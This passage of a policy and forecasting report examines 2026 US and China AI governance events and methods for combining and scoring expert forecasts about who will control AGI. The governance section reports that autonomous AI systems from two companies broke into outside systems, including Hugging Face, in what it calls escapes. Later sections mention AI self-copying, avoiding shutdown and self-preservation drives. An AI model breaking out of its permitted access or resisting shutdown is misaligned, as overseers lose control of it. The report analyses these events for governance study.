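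In 2026 the Trump administration concluded instead that the rivalry was a reason to let companies move fast. *Trump names national intelligence chief* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Trump resisted tighter regulation on the grounds that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage. On 4 October he confirmed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as head of a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high".

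The experts who expect rivalry to produce a government project could still be right. The workshop participants who made that argument were imagining that China was catching up, whereas in 2026 Trump was calling the United States the world leader. As long as officials believe that American companies are ahead, rivalry can be a reason to leave those companies alone. The year's events should therefore lower confidence in forecasts of a government project by 2027 or 2028, such as Aschenbrenner's. They are much weaker evidence about what Washington would do if a Chinese laboratory took the lead.

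### What the US–China talks produced

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. It was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

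On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But major disputes remain over AI chips and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Also on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of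 globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

None of these agreements limits who may build advanced AI or how powerful it may become. An alert channel helps each government avoid mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The principle about military decisions applies to the use of AI, and it would be hard to verify because outsiders can't easily tell whether an officer reviewed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

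The talks are a reason to raise forecasts of further narrow agreements on accidents, testing and military use. They are a much weaker reason to raise Sentinel's 6.6% for an international AI agency that includes both countries, or Metaculus users' 9% for a US–China agreement before 2029 to limit frontier development. Trump's opposition to global regulation matters most for forecasts with deadlines like these, because his term runs until January 2029. A forecast for 2035 also depends on what at least one later president wants.

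The two governments also disagree about where to make rules. The title of a commentary by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, sums up the international meetings that preceded the September announcement. At one of them, in Shanghai, Xi called for a "symphony of international cooperation" and urged countries to use open-source AI. Washington and Beijing could therefore keep talking while common rules for everyone else make no progress. This would fit the low scores CFR's respondents gave the coherence of governance.

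### Fast progress and slow institutions

Experts disagree about whether rapid AI progress makes a government project more likely. Aschenbrenner expects it to alarm Washington into starting one, while some workshop participants thought it might move too fast for the government to respond. Both effects could be real, and the outcome would then depend on how early officials recognise the stakes. If a project takes two years to set up, three years' warning before AGI would be enough, but one year's would not.

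*AI 2027* considers major government intervention unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in Wave 9 of LEAP, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. Speed could also affect the form of a government project. *The US Government's Role* argues that a project to build AIR-10 within a few years would almost certainly rely on private talent, through a contractor or a consortium, because the government would need longer to develop its own.

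In 2026 the American government acted faster when it could use existing powers than when it needed new ones. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the government issued its export-control directive on two Anthropic models three days after the company launched one of them, Fable 5. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for all customers because complying selectively was difficult. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

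The Super Intelligence Force also works at the slower pace. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play. Counting from early October, its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

This partly resembles the debate in Washington that Aschenbrenner predicted for 2026 or 2027, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer helps lead the task force. But the task force's question is much broader than whether to start a government project. The government would also have to commit to such a project soon after the report to have it running by 2028.

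The contrast between the directive and the legislation should raise forecasts of control through existing powers relative to forecasts of a new government laboratory. It may also justify slightly raising the workshop's 3% for legal compulsion. One participant had pointed out that the government used Title I of the Defense Production Act during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, the directive made a company withhold a product. An order to build one, which is what the workshop meant by legal compulsion, might be much harder to enforce if engineers resigned or worked slowly.

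### Did the break-ins lead to binding rules?

Experts mostly agree that a serious accident would increase government involvement, but they disagree about how much. Most of CFR's respondents expected more coherent international rules, some LEAP forecasters expected protective mandates, and one workshop participant considered nationalization possible.

In July 2026, autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Khaleej Times describes this as the first in a series of escapes. Anthropic's agents also entered outside systems. Both companies then paused some of their work. The main American measures of the year were as follows.

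| Measure | Date in 2026 | Does it bind developers? | Did the break-ins cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control directive on two Anthropic models | 12 June | Yes | No, it preceded the Hugging Face break-in |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | After the break-ins | No | Yes |
| US–China alert channel | September | No | Plausibly |
| White House accord with technology companies | 29 September | No | Probably in part |
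| Super Intelligence Force | October | No | Probably in part |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | 19 November | Only if it becomes law | Perhaps, along with the election |

By early December, the break-ins had led to voluntary measures at the federal level but no new binding law. Company leaders signed the accord at the White House, committing to police themselves, and Trump called it "morally binding". The task force will review how companies report breaches and other incidents, but its charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Cybernews.

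The pauses support the argument of LEAP's late forecasters that voluntary restraint takes the place of state action. They also show that this arrangement is fragile, because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and its rivals can catch up while it waits. If a company that signed the accord causes a worse incident, supporters of self-regulation will lose their best evidence that it works.

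A forecaster who expected binding federal rules within six months of an incident on this scale should now think them less likely. The break-ins are weaker evidence of what would follow a disaster, because a breach of a model-sharing platform falls far short of the deaths or damage that LEAP counted as major harm. The panel did expect cyberattacks to be one of the most common causes of major harm, along with AI errors in critical infrastructure, so the break-ins may be an early, much smaller example of the kind of event it expected.

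A true test may be years away. The panel put the chance of a major harm event by 2050 at 62%. If one does happen by then, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies only about a 16% chance of one by 2031.

### What Congress might still do

The FRONTIER Act is the clearest federal attempt to set binding rules, and it predates most of the political reaction to the break-ins. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original text would also have stopped states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

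On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set minimum federal rules and let stricter state laws survive, rather than replace state rules. The change came 16 days after an election in which the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, so the break-ins may have influenced it less than the new balance of power did. The two causes are hard to separate, because the break-ins may also have influenced the election.

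Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for a mandatory, risk-based framework for frontier developers. The law firm is cautious about the prospects for legislation because Democrats control Congress and a Republican holds the presidency. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

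If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him. With every member voting and every Democrat in favour, supporters would need this many Republicans:

House: 290 − 259 = 31

Senate: 67 − 56 = 11

These numbers are high but plausible for an issue that divides Republicans. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But rejecting a ban on state laws is easier than agreeing on federal laws, so the vote is only weak evidence that Congress could override a veto.

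The election is a reason to raise forecasts of binding federal rules by 2028, though a weaker one than the size of the Democratic majorities suggests. It has little bearing on forecasts of a government-led project. Rules for private developers are written on the assumption that those developers will keep building the systems, and Congress could pass a strict version of the FRONTIER Act without giving officials any right to the finished models.

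### Ideology and technical capacity

Workshop participants cited ideology as one of the main reasons they expected the government to support companies rather than take over. *The US Government's Role* describes nationalization and legal compulsion as outside the political orthodoxy of the time. Cheng and Katzke also see political resistance as an obstacle to a full takeover. Experts therefore mostly agree that American ideology makes a government project less likely, but disagree about whether national security concerns could override it.

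The White House's treatment of state laws in 2026 fits their description. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. His bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In December 2025, Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

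The June directive makes it harder to describe the administration as light-touch. The administration opposed imposing lasting duties on large developers as a group, which makes a licensing system less likely. But it was willing to intervene against a single company when it saw a threat to national security, which makes sudden, selective control more likely.

The president's ideology also isn't the whole country's. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers, from 42 states, who signed a letter in June opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. He also beat a sitting state senator in a primary that month by 69.5% to 30.5%, although the result alone doesn't show how much voters cared about his AI bill. An exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring gives more direct evidence, with 56% of voters calling AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

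States have been acting on this concern since before the break-ins. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite a trade group's request for a veto. The group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) were enacted. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress after an election that left Democrats with 30 governorships.

More state laws should raise forecasts of binding rules for American developers. They should hardly affect CFR's forecast of international coherence, even if every state's rules differ, because only rules that countries share count towards that score.

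A lack of technical expertise is a separate obstacle to government control, because officials can't run an AI project well if they don't understand the systems. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. If developers cooperate with the voluntary previews in Trump's June executive order, officials will learn about powerful systems earlier. This would weaken the workshop's objection that the government might not notice an important system in time. But it would mostly help with interventions after training, which don't count as government-led projects.

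Clayton's appointment is also slightly relevant to the workshop's 46% for military or intelligence control of a government-led project, because an intelligence chief now leads federal AI policy, with a Pentagon official among his colleagues. But the task force's leaders also include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office, and coordinating policy is very different from running a laboratory.

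### Europe's new powers

The EU enforcement powers that LEAP's early forecasters were watching took effect on 2 August 2026. This shouldn't change the panel's forecast, because the forecasters knew the date when they answered. New evidence would come only from how the EU uses the powers, or from a long period in which it had reason to use them and didn't.

A GovAI study of earlier releases, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026), reports that 11% of 375 language models reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% for the UK. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, accounted for most of the regulatory delays, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any during the period they studied.

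A delay over personal data wouldn't count as the safety restriction that LEAP asked about, so the study is a reason not to treat every late European launch as a sign of that restriction. It is much weaker evidence about the period after August, when companies could change their behaviour because the EU has stronger powers, even if the EU never uses them.

### Who can pay

Experts also disagree about whether high costs make government involvement more or less likely. *The US Government's Role* calls cost "double-edged", because a huge expense could make public money necessary or deter Congress from providing it.

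CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, about 33 times as much. The real gap is probably smaller, because the federal figure leaves out military research and the private one covers much more than research. CFR also quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country. The United States, whose government the workshop was asking about, is presumably an exception.

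These figures weaken the case for a government laboratory much more than the case for government control, because a consortium, or a law that gives officials power over training, might need little public money. A government can have the legal authority to switch off privately funded computers.

In 2026 it also became less clear that money was the main limit on private developers. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and on 9 November the US Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes changes to federal permitting. If land, electricity and local consent become scarcer than capital, companies may need help that only governments can give, and officials could ask for a say over training in return. This is speculation, and it would justify only a small increase in the forecast probability of a consortium or private contract.

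### Few builders or many

CFR's respondents were almost evenly divided over whether frontier capability will spread, but experts seem to disagree less about what would happen if it did. A government can control three companies more easily than fifty, and a treaty is easier to monitor when few countries can break it. *The Closing Window* argues that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could eventually make it impossible for governments to restrain AI. It advises governments to act early because the point of no return may go unnoticed.

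But more builders also mean more chances that one will be careless, which could persuade a government to block a release sooner. Most of CFR's respondents expected the nationalization of a leading laboratory to concentrate capability, so a link between concentration and government control wouldn't show which caused the other.

Open releases can weaken a government's control over advanced models even if only two or three organisations can train them. Anthropic could suspend access in response to the June directive because customers used the models through its own service. If a developer had released an equally capable model for anyone to download, the government could have ordered the developer to remove the file, but copies would have remained on other people's computers.

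American and Chinese policymakers tried to influence how far AI capability spreads in 2026, but in opposite directions. Members of both parties in Congress pushed for tighter controls on AI chip exports, according to Lau and colleagues. Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group that includes China and India, The Daily Jagran reports. These efforts aren't evidence of how many actors can reach the frontier, so they don't support either half of CFR's panel.

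The FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable to more efficient training because its 10²⁶ threshold counts computing operations rather than abilities. Suppose better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year. After about 3.3 years, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today would need only a tenth as many, and its developer would escape the rules. The largest laboratories would probably remain covered, because they would use the computing they saved to train still better models.

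### How far one year should move a forecast for 2035

An event should change a forecast only to the extent that it was more likely under one outcome than another. Suppose a forecaster in June 2026 gave a 60% chance of binding federal rules for frontier developers by 2035. They might have expected no such rules by the end of 2026 with a probability of 80% if the rules were coming eventually, and 95% if they weren't. Seeing only voluntary measures would lower the forecast to:

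(0.60 × 0.80) ÷ (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.95) ≈ 56%

Now suppose the deadline was the end of 2027 and the forecaster again started at 60%. Rules coming that soon would be more likely to have arrived already, so the 80% might be 60%. The same news would then lower the forecast to about 49%. All these inputs are invented, but the example shows why the events of 2026 should affect predictions for 2027 or 2028 much more than predictions for 2035.

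The accord, the opposition to Utah's bill and the speech against global regulation all reflected the views of one president. Counting them as three independent signs of how the United States will govern AGI would exaggerate their weight, especially in forecasts that extend beyond his term.

Most of the forecasts also concern conditions that didn't exist in 2026. Officials who are content with self-policing today might behave very differently if an AI system could do the work of an entire research laboratory, or if China had such a system first.

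| Factor | Direction | Who cites it | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China rivalry | Towards government control; disputed for shared rules | Workshop participants, Aschenbrenner, Cheng and Katzke, CFR respondents | The White House used rivalry as a reason for light regulation; talks produced narrow agreements |
| Speed of AI progress | Disputed: it may alarm governments or leave them behind | Workshop participants, Aschenbrenner, *AI 2027*, LEAP forecasters | An export-control directive within three days of a launch; no comprehensive federal law by December |
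| Accidents and incidents | Towards stricter and more coherent rules; disputed in strength | CFR respondents, LEAP forecasters, one workshop participant | Company pauses and a voluntary accord after the break-ins; binding federal bill still pending |
| Ideology and technical capacity | Against a government project | Workshop participants, Cheng and Katzke | White House opposition to state rules, but selective use of national security powers; Democratic gains in Congress |
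| Cost | Disputed: high cost may require public money or discourage Congress | *The US Government’s Role*, workshop participants | Private investment still far above federal nondefence research; growing local resistance to data centres |
| Spread of capability | Many builders make control and treaties harder, but may prompt earlier restrictions | CFR respondents, *The Closing Window* | Pressure for tighter chip controls in the United States; Chinese support for open-source AI |

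## How to elicit, combine and score these judgements

Most of the weaknesses in these exercises come from how people worded the questions and reported the answers, so the organisers of the next panel could avoid many of them. Better methods can show more clearly what a panel believes, why its members disagree, and which events in the next few years should change their minds, though they can't reveal who will control AGI.

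### A procedure for the next panel

These steps keep what worked in the earlier exercises and fix some of what didn't:

1. Write a question with a date, a set of outcomes that can't overlap, and rules for deciding which one occurred.
2. Choose the panel and publish its make-up, including how many people declined.
3. Have each member enter forecasts and reasons before seeing anyone else's.
4. Ask how the forecasts would change under different conditions.
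5. Let members read each other's reasons, discuss them and revise.
6. Publish every member's initial and final answers under a pseudonym.

The IAPS workshop would have been more informative with more precise outcomes. Its 66% probability of anything other than a government-led project covered very different arrangements. Organisers could instead ask two factual questions about the first AIR-10 system, assuming that a US developer builds it by the end of 2035. The answers combine into four possible outcomes, exactly one of which must occur.

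| Could the government decide when training started and stopped? | Did it acquire a copy to use as it liked? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A government-led project, as IAPS defines it |
| Yes | No | Officials can halt a company's training run, but the company keeps the model |
| No | Yes | A law makes a company hand over a finished model |
| No | No | A company trains the model and keeps it |

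If panellists divided 100% among these rows, readers could see whether the panel expects companies to stay free of government control or officials to have only one of the two powers. A government might keep its powers secret, so the rules should also name the judges, the evidence they may use and the date by which they must decide. If the judges can't establish the facts, they should cancel the question rather than guess.

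A description of the panel should show who is missing. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, did this for its latest survey. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, the group invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 responses. It warned that staff of frontier companies were probably underrepresented, because it found participants through journals and conferences where those companies now publish less. A governance panel with the same gap would include too few of the people who deal with officials over unreleased models.

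Written reasons are most useful if forecasters give them before the discussion, when a confident colleague can't yet have influenced them. They also show when someone has misread the question. For example, someone who explains a high forecast by saying that the Pentagon already buys AI has probably overlooked the part of the question about control over training.

The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions when it asked LEAP's panel how many people would die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and how many if it is rapid. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. A single forecast would have hidden how much the panel thinks the number depends on AI. Organisers could similarly ask how likely a government-led project is if a Chinese developer has the best model in 2030, and how likely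 it is if an American developer does.

Letting people revise their answers may change little, as at the IAPS workshop, but it allows them to correct mistakes. If the organisers publish individual answers, outsiders can combine them in other ways and separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, as LEAP does. Outsiders can also compare each person's forecasts with their wishes if the organisers ask what is desirable.

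### Tasks and occupations

Similar questions can get very different answers even when carefully defined, as the AI Impacts surveys show. For the 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

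An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. They were 69 years apart.

| Survey taken | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the latest of these editions in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The gap in years between the two forecast dates has narrowed, but mainly because both dates moved closer. In the 2022 survey, full automation of occupations was forecast to be 3.7 times as far away as automation of tasks, counting from the survey year. That ratio rose to 3.9 in 2023 and 4.1 in 2024, so there is no sign that researchers have become more consistent.

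Chance can't explain a difference of this size, since 1,714 people answered the question about tasks in 2023 and 774 answered the one about occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have imagined employers actually replacing their workers, despite the instructions.

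The format of the question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023, answers in the first format implied a 50% chance that all tasks would be automated within 17 years, while answers in the second implied 34 years. The researchers gave the formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

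AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that other writers have cited the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations, which can hide the inconsistency between the two. The paper combines both dates into one estimate. This makes selective quotation harder, but it also hides the inconsistency unless the separate dates appear beside the combined estimate.

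Nobody has run a comparable test on forecasts of who will control AGI, though it would take little effort. Organisers could ask a random half of a panel for the chance that the US government will lead the decisive project, and the other half for the chance that it won't. The two averages should add up to about 100%. If they added up to 125%, the wording would affect the result more than most of the disagreements in this field do.

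### Combining 2% and 60%

Suppose two forecasters give the same event chances of 2% and 60%. The ordinary mean is 31%. The main alternative is to convert each probability into odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), take the geometric mean, and convert back:

2% is odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.0204

60% is odds of 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5

√(0.0204 × 1.5) ≈ 0.175

0.175 ÷ (1 + 0.175) ≈ 15%

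The result is half as large because 2% (odds of 49 to 1 against) is a much more extreme opinion than 60% (3 to 2 in favour).

The mean makes sense if one forecaster is right and the organisers can't tell which. For example, both might claim to know whether a secret government project exists when only one does. If their forecasts for an event are 2% and 60%, and each is equally likely to be the one who knows, the event's probability is the mean, 31%.

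The geometric mean is easier to defend if both forecasters are reasonable but have different parts of the evidence. It also gives the same result whether you update the forecasts before or after combining them. Suppose some news should double everyone's odds. The two forecasts rise to about 4% and 75%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 26%, the same as doubling the odds of the original 15%. With the ordinary mean, averaging the updated forecasts gives 39%, but doubling the odds of the original 31% gives 47%.

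When a question has several exclusive outcomes, an advantage of the ordinary mean is that the combined probabilities still add up to 100%. Suppose the first forecaster splits the remaining 98% equally between two other outcomes, and the second does the same with the remaining 40%. The means are then 31%, 34.5% and 34.5%. The geometric method gives 15%, 33% and 33%, which add up to only 81%, so the organisers would have to rescale them.

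The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small numbers. If the first forecaster enters 0.1% instead of 2%, perhaps because both mean "almost impossible" to them, the geometric mean falls from 15% to below 4%, while the ordinary mean falls by only one percentage point. A single forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast zero.

For a governance panel, the ordinary mean is probably the better default, because participants are dividing probability among a list of outcomes and many of them aren't used to choosing between 0.1% and 2%. A median limits the effect of extreme answers in both directions but can differ greatly from the mean. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a mean chance of 18.3% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and lasting disempowerment, according to Portfolio, while the median was 10%. When forecasts are as far apart as 2% and 60%, readers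 learn more from the reasons behind them than from any average.

### Giving some experts more weight

Organisers could also give more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model. Experts answer test questions in their own field to which the organisers already know the answers. For each quantity, they give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being too low.

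Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value once, above the highest value once, and into each of the two ranges between them nine times. Suppose Anna's counts, from lowest to highest, are 1, 10, 8 and 1, while Ben's are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Ben's ranges are too narrow, since the truth fell outside them eight times instead of the expected two. Cooke's measure of accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. It is about 0.97 for Anna and 0.006 for Ben.

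The organisers multiply this accuracy score by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges so that experts can't score well by being vague about everything. Experts whose accuracy falls below a chosen threshold, probably including Ben, get no weight.

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had used the model. The weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 32 of them when both were scored on the questions used to set the weights. That comparison favours the weighted forecasts, so the reviewers also set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored both kinds of forecast on the rest. The weighted forecasts then did better in 26 of the 33 studies. They did better because their ranges were more informative, though on the held-back questions they were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. This is good evidence that weighting can help,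 although Cooke invented the method.

The model is harder to apply to AGI governance, because nobody knows which test questions measure the right skill. Organisers could ask how many state AI bills will pass next year, or how many days an agency will take to publish a rule. An expert could do very well on these and still not know what a president would do if China were about to build AGI. The model also works with quantities, so it is better suited to forecasting when a government will take control than whether it will.

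In a group of eleven, the threshold might leave only two or three people with any influence. If they all came from the same agency, the panel would lose the variety that eleven people were invited to provide. Organisers should therefore publish the equal-weight average alongside any weighted one.

### Why one outcome proves so little

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened:

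Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe.

The earlier exercises included forecasts of 13% (Metaculus, as cited by IAPS), 34% (the workshop) and 40% (Kalshi). These forecasts concerned different events, so they can't be scored against each other. But suppose three people gave these figures for the same question, and the true chance was 34%.

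| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.757 | 0.017 | 0.269 |
| 34% | 0.436 | 0.116 | 0.224 |
| 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.228 |

The forecaster who gave the correct probability, 34%, can't get the best score. The 40% forecaster gets it if the event happens, and the 13% forecaster gets it if the event doesn't. Since the event has a 66% chance of not happening, the most likely winner is the 13% forecaster, whose forecast was furthest from the correct probability.

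Skill becomes visible only over many questions. If every question had a true chance of 34% and the outcomes were independent, it would take about 80 questions before the expected difference between the scores of the 34% and 13% forecasters was twice its standard error. Separating 34% from 40% would take about 1,000. But there will be only one first AGI, and a conditional forecast such as the workshop's can't be scored if its condition isn't met.

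### Questions that resolve sooner

Short-term questions are most useful if they are relevant to the distant outcome. A conditional tree makes the connection explicit. It starts with an early event, branches on whether that event happens, and gives a probability for the final outcome at the end of each branch.

In this invented example, a forecaster assumes that AIR-10 first appears in the United States between 2031 and 2035. She considers whether by the end of 2028 the government will gain the legal power to stop frontier training runs, and whether by the end of 2030 it will gain a right to copies of finished models.

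| Power to stop training by 2028? | Right to copies by 2030? | Chance of this path | Chance of a government-led project | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (30%) | Yes (40%) | 12% | 80% | 9.6% |
| Yes (30%) | No (60%) | 18% | 30% | 5.4% |
| No (70%) | Yes (15%) | 10.5% | 60% | 6.3% |
| No (70%) | No (85%) | 59.5% | 20% | 11.9% |

The contributions add up to about 33%. By the end of 2028 she will have reason to move to 50% or 26%, depending on whether the government has the power to stop training. Someone else might also start at 33% but give nearly the same figure on every path. Their tree would show that they expect a government to act only at the last moment, if at all, and that little that happens before 2031 would change their forecast.

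More than a third of her 33% comes from the case where neither event happens, and short-term questions can't settle that part of the forecast.

Governments can use such questions to decide when to revisit their plans. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should trigger a review, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. A governance trigger could be a law giving officials access to models before release. Writing the triggers down would make it harder for officials to explain away a warning.

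### Disagreement that survives discussion

Two months of structured discussion between people with opposite views of AI risk barely changed their forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts in April and May 2023. They discussed whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts cited a change unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, which was that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

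The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Ignorance of those arguments is therefore a poor explanation for their disagreement. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

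The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if such a group found these abilities, and concerned participants would become less worried if none did. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

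A crux can change one person's forecast a lot without narrowing a disagreement. In the researchers' example, a concerned participant starts at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower their forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. (These average to the starting forecast, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.) If a sceptic's forecast stayed the same either way, a yes would narrow the gap between them and a no would widen it. The two groups also mostly cared about different questions. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI that visibly seeks power.

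Part of the remaining gap comes from deeper assumptions. Sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The groups also disagreed about how well society will respond to dangerous AI, which is partly a disagreement about governance.

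The organisers chose the study's 22 participants because they disagreed, so the study is weak evidence of how far apart experts are in general. It is much better evidence that discussion alone may not be enough to resolve a disagreement. Averaging wouldn't resolve it either, because almost nobody in either camp would recognise their own view in the combined figure. The mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%.

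Medians can also make a panel look united when it isn't. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), 75 researchers in AI safety and governance assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of five explanations, including a hostile superintelligence, a war and deliberate misuse. The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for all five, and 20% for "other scenarios". But the respondents disagreed about which scenarios were likely. Each scenario got a probability of 70% or more from at least one person, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios.

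Individual answers typically differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. That is between a third and two-thirds of the difference in a completely polarised group, which would be about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different explanation. Respondents weren't confident, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

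Some of the disagreement may have come from the wording. One respondent was unsure whether to count catastrophes that happen because humanity lacks a beneficial AI that could have prevented them. The organisers had meant to include these and agreed that they should have said so. A governance panel could have the same problem if it didn't specify whether a government that declines to use its power over a project still controls the project.

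Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs that go with high and low estimates of risk. His 111 respondents, about 10% of those he invited, tended towards one of two sets of views. In one, AI is a tool that people can control and switch off. In the other, it is an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents who knew less about AI safety research leaned towards the tool view. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept fairly well or well.

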